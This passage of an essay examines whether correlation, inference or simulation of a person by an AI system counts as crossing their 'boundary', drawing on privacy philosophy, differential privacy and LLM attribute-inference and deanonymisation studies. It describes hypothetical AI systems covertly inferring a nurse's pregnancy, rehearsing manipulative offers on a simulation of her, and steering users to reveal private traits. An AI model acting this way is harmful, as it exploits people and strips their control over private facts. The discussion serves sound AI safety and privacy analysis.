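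*«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests a way to avoid calling correlation a crossing. An agent that reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function, and counts them all as itself. The juror's distant machine would then be inside her boundary. Critch thinks this only moves the problem, because the agent still has to decide which algorithms are similar enough to count as the same. The solution is also unattractive as a safety rule, since an AI system running a good enough copy of a person could count as part of that person.

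### Harm from one's own reasoning

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, describes a danger that may require no new signal from outside. A person who reasons about their surroundings builds a model of them, and if the surroundings contain something malicious, an accurate model may too. In Nesov's simplest case, someone runs a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, on their own computer. In the more general case, they invent the trojan themselves from clues and guesses, then release it at home without realizing it is bad for them, so it never passes through a communication channel in a recognizable form. Nesov's main example is a model that an agent builds to understand its environment and that then takes over the agent's mind.

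In a less exotic version, a man might work out what a blackmailer would probably demand and start complying before the blackmailer contacts him. The blackmailer gets what he wants, but the victim was influenced only by his own reasoning. Nesov concludes that restricting how the environment causally influences the inside of a boundary can't prevent this sort of control.

A correlation measure could detect this kind of control, because the man's model matches the blackmailer's plans. But it would also detect a hiker's accurate beliefs about bears. The correlation is equally strong in both cases, and only its effect on the person differs. Nesov adds that this kind of control would be more the defender's own fault, and Lakin agrees that only the defender can reliably take responsibility for preventing it. That seems too harsh if an AI system has deliberately scattered the clues. But those clues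 would have come in through the senses, so a definition of manipulation could cover them without a ban on correlation.

### What a ban on correlation would forbid

People are correlated with almost everything around them. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two strangers each carry an umbrella on 90 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. They will make the same choice 82 per cent of the time, so one stranger's choice carries 0.32 bits of information about the other's, though neither has noticed the other. Twins share genes, and people who grew up in the same country share songs, jokes and opinions. Nobody has crossed anyone's boundary in these cases, and neither did the AI system when an outside coin toss set both its memory and the juror's leaning.

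A defender can reply that correlation should count only when the boundary fails to screen it off. The strangers learn about the rain through their senses, so someone who already knows what each of them saw learns nothing more by comparing their umbrellas. This condition excludes much innocent correlation, but what a person perceives at the moment can't screen off everything they learned before. A woman indoors who remembers where she parked has a belief that matches her car's position, even though she can't see the car. If unscreened correlation at a given moment were a violation, remembering anything true about the world would be a violation too.

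Garrabrant suggests treating the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary. The rule would then permit the correlations in the cases of the parked car, the twins and the common culture, because they all arose in the past. But a person's past might also include an AI system that spent years shaping their opinions as a child. If the boundary includes everything in the person's past, it screens off that influence too, and the rule permits it. Someone would have to decide which parts of the past to include, and the correlations don't settle that.

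Correlation also has no direction. If an AI system's memory matches a juror's leaning, the system may have read her mind or changed it, or she may have read the system's memory. The correlation could be the same in all three cases, so a court that knew only its strength could not tell whom to blame or what to stop.

Garrabrant called his own symmetric picture a mistake because "logical mutual information is not symmetric". He added that finite factored sets, his mathematical framework for reasoning about independence, could not yet express which way information flows, and that this needed fixing.

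Critch's measures have a direction because they run from one time step to the next, but they miss the case of the juror's distant copy, which was the best reason to prefer correlation. A theory of logical information with a direction might handle both the direction and the copy, but that is close to the theory of logical causality that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* found to be missing.

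### Why a useful assistant has to correlate with its user

The most practical objection is that a ban on correlation would prohibit helping people. Let N be what a user needs and X what an assistant does. If X is independent of N, then

P(success) = Σₓ p(x) · P(x suits N) ≤ maxₓ P(x suits N)

The left side is an average over the assistant's possible actions, and an average can't exceed its largest term. So the assistant does no better than one that performs the same action for everybody. If there are eight equally likely needs and each action suits only one, it succeeds one time in eight. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, its actions must carry at least 2.89 of the 3 bits that specify the need.

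This argument refutes a ban on all correlation, but not the version that excludes whatever the boundary screens off. When a user asks for a train ticket to Leeds, the request is one of her actions, and it screens off her wish from the assistant's purchase. The same applies to any conclusion the assistant draws from her requests alone, because processing a message can't add information about its source. The assistant also has to remember what she said last week, so the boundary has to include a record of her past actions.

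Some assistance depends on correlations that a person's actions don't explain. An insulin pump responds to a patient's blood sugar, which she may be unable to feel and has not reported. The pump works only because a sensor makes its state depend on what is happening inside her. A rule against unscreened correlation would prohibit the pump, unless the engineer redrew her boundary, as with the paralysed man's implant, or added an exception for consent.

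### The dispute over Markov blankets in biology

Biologists and philosophers have debated whether statistical independence can mark the edge of a living thing. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed the free energy principle, a theory that living systems persist, roughly, by limiting their surprise at what they sense. They divide the world into internal, sensory, active and external states, much as Critch does, and call the sensory and active states together a Markov blanket.

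In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that this literature confuses two things. They call one a "Pearl blanket", a feature of a statistical model that helps scientists simplify calculations. They call the other a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare the confusion to mistaking a map for the territory, and argue that getting from one kind of blanket to the other requires further assumptions.

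Their criticism of Friston's best-known simulation illustrates these assumptions. In the simulation, a "primordial soup" of particles attract, repel and chemically affect one another until they form a blob. Friston recorded which particles had electrochemical effects on which others, designated the eight most densely connected ones as the inside, and traced the blanket from there. The result looks like a cell with a membrane. But Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he gave no reason for ignoring the simulation's mechanical forces. He also had to choose the inside before he could find the blanket, so he couldn't have used the blanket to discover what was inside.

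Their knee-jerk reflex example is more troubling for a theory of violation. The spinal neurons that make a patient's leg kick can fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or because the patient's brain sends a command. If the command is the inside, its blanket has to include its causes, its effects and any other causes of those effects. The hammer is another cause of the neurons' firing, so it belongs to the blanket.

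Statistically, the hammer has to be part of the patient's boundary. Once an observer knows that the neurons fired, learning that no hammer struck makes a command from the brain more likely. The command and the hammer are therefore dependent given the firing, even if they were independent before. But a safety rule should treat the hammer as part of the outside, especially if an attacker is holding it. Otherwise, hitting the patient with the hammer wouldn't count as crossing his boundary.

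Critch's infiltration avoids this problem by predicting the next state from present ones, without holding a later effect fixed. It still depends on how someone divides up the world, because conditional independence is relative to a model, as Bruineberg and colleagues stress. A more detailed model of the reflex would include the tendon, and then the hammer would no longer act directly on the neurons. Critch defines his variables over the complete state of the world, which answers the objection in principle, but no auditor will ever have a complete description of that state.

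One of the 35 commentaries that Cambridge University Press published on the article replies that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions doesn't make the choice arbitrary. This is reasonable in biology, where scientists with different questions might draw different boundaries around the same cell. It is less reassuring for a safety rule, because the developer of an AI system could choose the boundary under which the system had done nothing wrong.

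Yon and Corlett (2022), in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, credit the article with clarifying what blankets can do, and suggest that agents may also use something like a blanket in their own thinking. To learn what its actions do, an agent has to treat itself as separate from the thing it acts on, and know that changing a cause changes its effect but changing the effect does not change the cause. A blanket of that kind would need a causal direction, which plain correlation lacks.

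The dispute undermines the step from "these variables are dependent" to "something has crossed a real boundary", because another choice of variables may remove the dependence. Independence may still help in finding boundaries. Causal claims also rely on models, but an investigator can test some of these claims by intervening, for example by striking the knee and watching the leg.

### The smoker who took no part

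Researchers on privacy have had a similar argument about what it means for a database to reveal something about a person. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. An algorithm with some randomness in it meets the standard if, for any two databases D and D* that differ in one person's data, and for any output o,

Pr[output o from D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output o from D*]

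The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. If ε is 0, changing that data doesn't affect the probability of any result.

A standard example in this field is a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker who took no part in the study has an insurer who knows that he smokes, reads the study and raises his premium. The insurer has learned something about his health, and he is worse off. But the study used none of his data, so changing that data would not have changed the result.

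If correlation is the standard, the study has revealed something about the smoker's inside, and perhaps violated his boundary. It would then have done the same to every other smoker in the world, and nearly any medical discovery would do the same to the people it applies to. Under differential privacy, the study has not breached his privacy, which is the more sensible conclusion. He may still have a complaint against the insurer for how it used the knowledge.

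Some researchers were nevertheless uneasy that differential privacy lets an adversary learn sensitive facts when people's data are related. Several papers concluded that the standard implicitly assumes either that the data are independent or that the adversary already knows everyone's data but one person's. Others denied that it makes either assumption. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to the difference between correlation and causation. Both sides were right about the mathematics but were considering different guarantees.

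Their example is a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so if both joined, the survey would have two data points that carry information about her. An adversary who reads the result could therefore learn more about Ada than ε seems to allow. To guarantee a limit on what the result reveals about each of them, one has to assume that their data are independent, and they are not.

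Tschantz and colleagues remove the assumption by replacing observation with intervention. If an experimenter changes only Ada's data point, Byron's stays the same, and the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two are related. They prove that requiring this bound for every possible population is equivalent to differential privacy. An engineer can check the bound by examining the algorithm, whereas checking a limit on correlation would also require knowing how everyone in the population is related to everyone else.

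The guarantee covers Ada's data point, not her disease status. Changing whether she has the disease could change Byron's data as well as her own, which doubles the limit from ε to 2ε. If a hundred relatives all inherited her status and took part, the limit would be 100ε. With ε at 0.1, the probability of a result could then change by a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets "from you", which you hand over and which differential privacy protects, and secrets "about you", which others may be able to supply.

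The causal reading is persuasive for the smoker but less so within a family. If Byron publishes his test result, he reveals something about Ada, whose genes are among the causes of that result. If Ada publishes hers, she reveals just as much about Byron, but changing his genes would not have changed her result, so a causal measure would show no information coming out of him. Yet an AI system that inferred his risk from her result could expose him as much as it would expose her by inferring her risk from his. Mutual information is the same in both cases, which here seems closer to what they would both care about.

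## Whether modelling a person is itself a violation

An AI system that worked out Byron's genetic risk from his mother's test result would know something private about him without having changed him or extracted anything from him. Whether that wrongs him is hard to settle in the abstract. It helps to follow one person and one AI system from casual observation to a full simulation, because the definitions of a boundary violation start to disagree at different points.

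### A nurse and a rostering system

Nadia is a nurse who is ten weeks pregnant and has told nobody at work. Her hospital uses an AI system to plan shifts and negotiate contracts with staff.

At first, the system records only what she does openly. She has stopped buying coffee with her staff card, asked not to help with X-rays, and swapped her night shifts for day shifts. The system hasn't influenced her, and exfiltration is 0 because the records contain only her actions. But the records correlate with her pregnancy, so the system has already broken a rule against all correlation. It hasn't broken the narrower rule that ignores correlation screened off by a person's boundary, because her actions account for all of the correlation.

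Next, the system infers that she is pregnant. Suppose that 2 per cent of the hospital's nurses are in early pregnancy and that, both among these nurses and among the rest, showing one of the signs makes the other signs no more likely.

| Sign | Pregnant nurses who show it | Other nurses who show it | Chance of pregnancy from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up coffee | 50% | 5% | 17% |
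| Avoids X-ray work | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Swaps nights for days | 40% | 10% | 7.5% |

Each sign alone leaves the probability of pregnancy below 50 per cent, but all three together raise it to 96 per cent. Nadia may reasonably have thought each one was harmless.

The inference adds no influence, outgoing information or correlation. The records already carried an average of 0.066 bits per nurse about who was pregnant, and no calculation on them can increase that. The figure doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract, so it is the same whether nobody reads the records or a manager sees the conclusion. But the best reason for counting outgoing information was that people should be able to choose what they reveal, and Nadia has lost that choice. She could have kept her secret only by doing the X-ray work she was avoiding to protect the pregnancy.

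The system then builds a simulation of Nadia that predicts how she would respond to almost any offer. If the system uses only what she has said and done, infiltration and exfiltration remain 0. Of the three notions, only correlation might distinguish the simulation from the earlier inference. If the simulation runs the same decision procedure as Nadia, their outputs are correlated like those of two calculators doing the same sum, and the system has her answer before she does.

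Then the system acts on a prediction. The hospital would pay up to £44,000 for a permanent contract. The simulation accepts any offer of £36,000 or more, because Nadia wants a secure job before the baby arrives. The system offers £36,000 and she signs. Two negotiators who knew neither limit might have settled near £40,000, so the prediction has cost her about £4,000 a year. The offer reached her through her eyes, so infiltration is still 0. The offer did influence her, as a generous one would have. The system has exploited a tendency that it did not corrupt, which davidad says is definitely not a violation.

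Finally, Nadia reads a staff notice about the system's predictions. She tries to evade them, as Lakin expected of people who think that others can predict them. She buys coffee that she doesn't drink, goes back to working nights and volunteers for X-ray duty. A system that didn't account for these efforts would now put her chance of being pregnant at 0.3 per cent, well below the average nurse's. If all pregnant nurses learned to behave like their colleagues, the correlation would disappear and, under a rule against correlation, their boundaries would be intact again. But the nurses would be worse off, because they would be doing work they had good reason to avoid.

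The notice caused this change, and would have done so even if the hospital had never bought the system. People can change their conduct because of a false rumour that someone is modelling them. A hospital could prevent the change by keeping its modelling secret, but secrecy would hardly make the modelling more acceptable. Evasion works only against a crude model, since a good enough simulation would predict the untouched coffee too.

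| What happens | Influence coming in | Information going out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system records open behaviour | None | Only through her actions | Yes, but her actions screen it off |
| It infers the pregnancy | None | No new bits, but she has lost control of the secret | Unchanged |
| It simulates her | None | None beyond her actions, unless the data came from a scan | Stronger, if the simulation runs her decision procedure |
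| It acts on a prediction | Yes, through her senses | None beyond her actions | Still present |
| She changes her conduct | Yes, through her senses | Her actions reveal less | Weaker |

Critch's two measures stay at 0 throughout, although Nadia ends up £4,000 a year poorer and pretending to drink coffee.

### The case that modelling can wrong someone

Lakin remarks that people you can simulate are not sovereign to you, which would mean that a person loses sovereignty by being simulated. This is stricter than Lakin's earlier condition in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, where a nation stays sovereign as long as nobody invades it. By that earlier standard, a nation would still be sovereign if a foreign spy knew its plans, although it would probably do badly in negotiations.

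Game theory makes the stricter condition precise. A system that treats Nadia as a player has to allow for what she might decide, but if a system can predict all her responses, she is an NPC (non-player character) to it, in davidad's sense. It can treat her responses as fixed facts about the world and pick the action that leads to its intended result.

But a correct prediction has to match what Nadia would really do. If she would turn down any offer below £40,000, so does her simulation, and the lowest offer that can succeed is £40,000. Being readable would then help her, because she would not have to convince anyone that she meant it. She can no longer bluff, but her own decision still determines the outcome. Lakin's remark is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it fits people who would give in if pressed, as most of us probably would.

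A simulation is more dangerous when the system can experiment on it. Nadia can refuse to answer a question, or walk out if she notices somebody pressing her. If her simulation refuses, the system can restart it and try again. Suppose the system tests 10,000 wordings of a bad offer, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of getting her to sign. The probability that at least one works is over 99.99 per cent, and the system only needs to send her that one. Lakin writes that a human mind maintains its integrity only if it can hold off informational manipulation. It is hard to see how Nadia could hold off an approach that the system had already rehearsed on a copy of her, although nothing happens to her until the system sends the message.

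Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that the wrong can occur earlier, when someone makes the inference. Their leading example is Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who had written the tweets. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after launching it.

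The charity's reasoning matched that of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people who let something become public, even by accident, have waived their right to privacy over it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that waiving a right must be done on purpose. People who absent-mindedly leave their keys in a car still own the car. Likewise, someone who publishes one fact without realizing that it reveals another has not waived her right to privacy over the second. In their example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage research, and a geneticist deduces from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. They conclude that he has violated her right to privacy.

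They also accept, more surprisingly, that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set about deducing her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he never told anyone. The hospital would likewise infringe Nadia's right as soon as its system set about working out that she was pregnant, since the hospital has every reason to think she wants to keep this private.

Several limits make the view less extreme. The right doesn't cover judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, because these are not facts a person holds in private. It covers only what an observer has reason to think the person would want to keep to herself. An infringement can also be justified overall, for example when someone tells the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her. And people have no duty to avoid inferences they can't help making. In one example,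 a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, and a guest who tastes the friend's coq au vin knows at once that the claim is untrue.

That last excuse is weaker for a machine, because engineers can decide whether a rostering system estimates who is pregnant, whereas the guest can't decide not to notice the taste. The engineers' control may be incomplete, since a system trained only to predict absences might learn to represent pregnancy even if nobody intended it. But the engineers could still prevent the system from reporting the estimate or using it in negotiations.

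### The case that it does not

Ordinary social life depends on inferring what people haven't said. Suppose a colleague notices the same three signs, guesses that Nadia is pregnant, and quietly takes over her X-ray duties so that she doesn't have to ask. The colleague has drawn the same conclusion as the AI system from much the same evidence, and has used it to help her. A rule against inferring what people withhold would forbid many tactful acts like this one.

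Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, according to which anyone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his main example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wants to keep his politics private and has no idea that the truck reveals them. Mainz thinks Tim has done nothing wrong, because Jones told him about the truck freely and the data were public.

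If every step that led to the conclusion was legitimate, it is hard to see where a violation could have occurred. Mainz compares this argument to Robert Nozick's historical theory of justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. davidad has said that his "night watchman" also descends from Nozick's concept, and both the principle and the boundaries proposal judge an outcome by what people did to bring it about.

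Mainz adds that Thomson and many others think nobody can violate a right to privacy merely by knowing something. If they are right, a violation must lie in how someone acquired the knowledge. Mainz also doubts that having a thought can violate anybody's rights, though he doesn't rely on this, since Tim's computer does the reasoning in the truck example.

His best objection to Rumbold and Wilson is that their view creates absurd duties. Suppose Tim already knows the correlation and knows he won't be able to help applying it. He would then have some obligation to look away when Jones drives home, and to cover his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, even if Jones wants him to listen. If Tim lacked the reasoning skills to draw the inference, he would have some obligation not to take an introductory logic course.

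It would be absurd to make a neighbour stop listening to a friend or give up an education to meet these duties, but developers can meet the equivalent duties for a machine through ordinary engineering. They can leave a variable out of a model, or decide not to train a system to make a particular prediction. The objection is therefore much weaker against a privacy right that applies to AI systems than against one that applies to people.

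Mainz also makes an exception that could apply very widely to AI. In a footnote, he imagines a doctor who asks a patient for innocent-looking facts because the doctor, unlike the patient, knows what they reveal. He suggests that the doctor may have obtained those facts illegitimately, by deception, in which case the principle would not protect the inference. An AI system with a good model of people could be in the doctor's position in most of its conversations. The exception would apply if the hospital's system asked Nadia whether she minded X-ray work in order to find out whether she was pregnant, but not if it asked only to plan the rota and noticed the pattern later.

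Encryption is a problem for the Inference Principle itself. Mainz relies on the idea that information is "closed under entailment", so that someone who waives her right over certain facts also waives it over whatever follows from them. Suppose Nadia posts an encrypted letter on a public website for her sister to decode. With a standard public-key method, the scrambled text and the published key together determine the original message, which stays secret only because working it out would take far too much computing. An AI system that managed the calculation would have inferred the letter from material that anyone was free to read. The principle implies that the system has not violated Nadia's right to privacy, but she encrypted the letter to keep that right. Mainz could accept this result, or say that access to the scrambled text isn't legitimate access to what it entails, but the second reply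 would mean giving up most of the principle.

The pregnancy case is a milder version of the same problem. In both cases the information, measured in bits, was already out, and the secret was protected by a lack of computing power or skill. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes this as a general effect in which people can no longer hide some things once software can do what only human experts could do before and is widely used.

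### Gathering, inferring and using

Refusing to share her data would not fully protect Nadia, because the system also learned from other nurses how often they show each sign. Mühlhoff (2023) points out in *Predictive privacy* that AI systems can make predictions about third parties by comparing their behaviour with the anonymous data of many other people. Those people may have agreed to share their data and lost nothing by it. The canteen and the rota office also held Nadia's records of coffee and shift swaps without harming her. Gathering the data therefore seems to have made the later steps possible rather than wronged her.

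The inference is a better candidate for the violation, though its conclusion might be false. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, the philosopher Lauritz Munch argues that an agency that collects data without examining it learns little about particular individuals, yet seems able to violate their right to privacy. He sees this as a problem for access accounts of privacy, so he proposes an "inquiry account", on which the right protects people against certain forms of inquiry.

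This account suits Nadia's case well. A hospital that sets out to discover which of its nurses are pregnant is inquiring into them, whatever it finds. A system that learns that she prefers day shifts so that it can assign them to her presumably isn't making the forbidden kind of inquiry. The account is harder to apply if nobody at the hospital asked about pregnancy and the system began to detect it because doing so reduced staff costs. Somebody would then have to decide whether a training objective can count as an inquiry.

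A 96 per cent probability that a nurse is pregnant may not amount to discovering that she is. Courts have a similar doubt about statistics. In a well-known type of case, a bus damages Smith's car, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company operates 80 per cent of the buses in the city. A civil court is supposed to find for whichever side is more likely to be right, yet judges have refused to find a company liable on such evidence. One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if another company's bus had done the damage. The rostering system has the same defect, because one in 25 of the nurses who show all three signs is not pregnant, and the system would give her the same probability.

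In separate work on statistical evidence, Munch argues that inferring information about someone is not necessarily morally different, for privacy, from observing it directly. He compares looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device to inferring its contents from statistics, and holds that the two may be equally objectionable if the evidence is about equally strong. He also notes that people intuitively treat statistics differently in the two settings, since relying on mere statistics seems to be what makes a court verdict objectionable but seems to make an intrusion on privacy less serious.

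Munch is right that uncertainty gives little protection. A manager who would deny a training place to a pregnant nurse will probably also deny it to one who is 96 per cent likely to be pregnant. The nurse who shows the signs but isn't pregnant loses the place too, and she can't correct the mistake if she never hears about it. Mainz defers a full reply to Munch, but suggests that his own principle explains why X-rays seem worse, since someone who X-rays a safe gets the information illegitimately from the start.

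The harm is easiest to see in how an inference is used. Holder (2020) discusses the American retailer Target, which inferred from a girl's purchases that she was pregnant. Target wanted to know the trimester and estimate the due date so that it could send coupons when she was about to start buying new things. In the hospital, the helpful colleague and the contract negotiator draw the same inference and differ only in what they do with it.

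The harm an inference can do also depends on how others would treat the person. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* recalls that being gay was mostly hidden when its author was a child, though an expert observer might have guessed long before anyone was told. Now it mostly isn't, so a profiling algorithm would have less to reveal, but in a country that punishes homosexuality the same algorithm could put someone's life in danger. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives a reason to worry about how inferences are used even where nobody is cruel. People want to affect the world intentionally, through their actions, not by having others read their minds. Nadia's pregnancy, for example, lowered her salary although she never chose to bring it into the negotiation.

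A rule that covered only use would let the hospital keep a permanent list of pregnant nurses and a working simulation of each, as long as it never used either. Nadia would have to trust the managers, and whoever replaced them, not to use the simulation of her.

### Power that nobody uses

Republican political philosophers, most famously Philip Pettit, think such dependence is already a wrong. In their view, anyone who has unchecked power to interfere with a person dominates that person, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave lives well only because the master happens to allow it. A commenter who pointed out that the boundaries proposal draws on libertarian philosophy added that the proposal's advocates would also have to deal with this idea.

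If the hospital builds a simulation of Nadia and leaves it unused, she is in a similar position. She still gets £40,000, but only because the managers have decided not to find out how little she would take. On the republican view, she has a complaint before anything happens to her, however many bits the simulation contains.

However, modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. A researcher who had a perfect simulation of Nadia but no way to reach her, directly or through others, would have no power over her. A hospital that could dismiss her at will would dominate her without predicting anything. A model increases the power of someone who can already affect the person, so the model and the means of affecting her have to be judged together.

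The remedy also differs from the one that a concern for secrecy would call for. Someone who objects to the knowledge itself will want the hospital to delete the simulation, while a republican could accept the simulation if Nadia's union could see every query and block the ones it objected to. The hospital would know as much about her as before, but it could no longer use the knowledge as it pleased.

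*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* applies a related idea of Pettit's to the courts. It explains the refusal to convict on bare statistics by appeal to a right to security. Security is a "robust" good, so it isn't enough that no harm happens to follow when someone puts other people's protected interests at risk. That person must also have a disposition of concern that guards against wrongfully harming them. Statistics leave open the possibility that a defendant is innocent, so a state that convicts on them alone makes defendants wrongfully insecure. A hospital that acted on its 96 per cent estimates would be open to the same criticism, because it would know that some of the nurses it passed over weren't pregnant but would have no way of sparing them.

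As a safety rule, a ban on domination would have the same defect as the simple control account of privacy, because a capable enough AI system would break it just by existing. Its designers could not fix this by making it well behaved, since even a kind master dominates. The republican answer would have to come from outside the system, from people and institutions able to overrule it. That may well be correct, but it is a requirement on how a society organizes its control of AI, and it can't be stated in terms of what passes between a system and a person.

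### Preferences that refer to Steve

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about AI alignment, argues that no rule about flows of influence or information can be enough. He imagines a membrane around a man called Steve that blocks both kinds of flow. An AI system that respects the membrane never affects what Steve does or experiences, and never has access to information inside him. The system could still hurt him in the way Bob did, by secretly mistreating minds that Steve would care about.

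Designers could patch that particular hole. Cederborg's main argument is that patching won't work in general. It concerns an AI system that is clever, powerful and autonomous, that takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each, and that gives everyone the same kind of membrane. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If the system can hurt Steve without piercing his membrane, it can want to avoid piercing the membrane and still want to hurt him.
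2. A clever system that wants to hurt him will find ways of doing so that no human designer could anticipate.
3. So the membrane protects him reliably only if it prevents the system from wanting to hurt him.
4. What the system wants for Steve depends on a decision about which preferences that refer to him it will adopt. If that decision lies outside his membrane, the membrane can't prevent it from going badly.
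5. So the membrane has to extend to that decision.

Cederborg calls this the "Extended Membrane" feature and presents it as necessary, though far from sufficient. He doesn't extend the membrane to everything Steve cares about, because different people's membranes would then conflict. If Steve and a stranger both care deeply about the same historical monument, they can't both have the final say over it, but each can have a say over preferences that refer to himself. Steve might still hate what the system does to the monument, but the system would not be trying to hurt him.

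Some people would find even the extended membrane immoral. Cederborg's example is Gregg, who regards most people as heretics and sincerely believes that any AI system has a duty to punish them as harshly as possible. Gregg would object because the membrane would let the heretics block their punishment. Cederborg replies that pleasing Gregg is incompatible with protecting individuals. He also uses Gregg against Critch's suggestion that boundaries might provide a fallback arrangement that billions of people could be regarded as having agreed to. Two people like Gregg who consider each other heretics would be enough to rule out any arrangement that everyone accepts.

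The argument is persuasive against the hope that a list of forbidden crossings could make a hostile superintelligence safe. Its second step is a judgement about capable attackers, not a proof, but the same judgement leads many people to doubt that humans could keep such a system locked in a box. The argument also brings out something that measurements of flow would miss. Two hospitals could run identical simulations of Nadia, one to find shifts that suit her and the other to find the lowest salary she will take. Until the hospitals act, there is no difference in what has passed between her and the two systems.

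The last step is less secure, because something other than Steve's membrane might prevent the system from adopting a preference to hurt him. For instance, its designers might give it no preferences about particular individuals, or build a tool that only follows instructions, which Cederborg explicitly leaves aside. His conclusion holds only if the membrane has to provide the protection by itself. It is also unclear whether extending a membrane to a decision would give Steve a veto, a vote, or just some influence. Cederborg admits that many cases will be unclear, but answers that designers can still reject any proposal that plainly leaves the decision outside the membrane. By that test, they would have to reject the definitions of Lakin and Critch as reliable protection in his scenario, because the process that gives an AI system its goals is part of Steve's environment.

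It is harder to decide what counts as referring to Steve. Gregg's preference is about heretics and needn't name anyone. If the membrane covers only preferences that name Steve, a system could adopt Gregg's preference and punish Steve as a heretic. If it covers every preference about people whose description he fits, he also gets a say over how the system treats patients, taxpayers and visitors to the monument, and so does everyone else who fits those descriptions. That would bring back the conflicts Cederborg wanted to avoid.

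## What AI models of people can infer, and whether that gives influence over them

The AI system in Nadia's hospital could infer her pregnancy, simulate her answers and profit from the simulation. How far real systems can do these things matters to the argument from domination, because a model of a person that gives no extra influence over her adds nothing to anyone's power over her. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, infer many traits well but predict individuals' answers much less reliably. They also seem to become surprisingly little more persuasive when given information about the person they are addressing.

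### Inferring what people did not mention

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test, run on models far weaker than today's. It used 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, to test how well nine language models could infer eight attributes of the commenters, such as age, income and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95 per cent of the time. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 deduced that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

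The researchers produced the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles and recording what they could infer. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful human reader, on forums chosen because people tend to reveal such things there. It is weak evidence about traits that no human reader would notice. The clearest change was that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and far less time.

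Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made conversation while secretly steering users towards harmless-looking remarks from which it could infer their attributes. Mainz's doctor does much the same with innocent-looking questions.

A stronger test uses a trait that people have declared somewhere the model can't see. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,511 members of the site Debate.org who identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. It also used 1,992 Reddit users, labelled by the partisan forum where other members consistently approved of their comments. The models had to infer each person's party from their posts, including those that weren't about politics.

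The researchers measured success with F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.606 when it guessed a Reddit user's party from their non-political comments in a single forum. When the researchers combined the model's most confident guesses about each user, the score rose to 0.799. The equivalent score on Debate.org was 0.685. Because the parties were evenly balanced, a score of 0.8 means being right about four times in five, which gives an observer roughly 0.28 of the one bit needed to specify a person's party. Posts about religion revealed more about a user's party than posts about sport or music.

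The Reddit users had won applause from fellow partisans, so their politics were probably easier to infer than a typical voter's. But both models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Lee and colleagues only had to write a prompt, while Mainz's data scientist had to train a model to learn what a pickup truck reveals about its owner's politics.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether language models could reconstruct people's profiles from the advertisements they saw, rather than from what they wrote. A model identified a person's preferred party 41.6 per cent of the time, well above the baselines, though income was harder to infer. In Critch's terms, advertisements reach a person through the passive boundary. An observer can therefore learn about someone without recording any of their actions, perhaps because advertisers have already chosen what to show them.

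Personality has proved harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three language models' judgements with people's scores on a standard personality measure. The highest correlation was 0.27, which accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in people's scores. The models gave much the same judgements when asked again, so their consistency was not evidence of accuracy.

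A model can sometimes guess a person's traits correctly from little information about them. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models identified gender and political orientation about as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones. For politics, the models may have relied only on user names and visual cues. Such a guess can still harm someone, but it is closer to a stereotype than to a model of that person.

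Inferred traits are of limited use to someone who doesn't know whose they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents (language models that can search the web and choose their own next steps) could identify people from anonymised profiles. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

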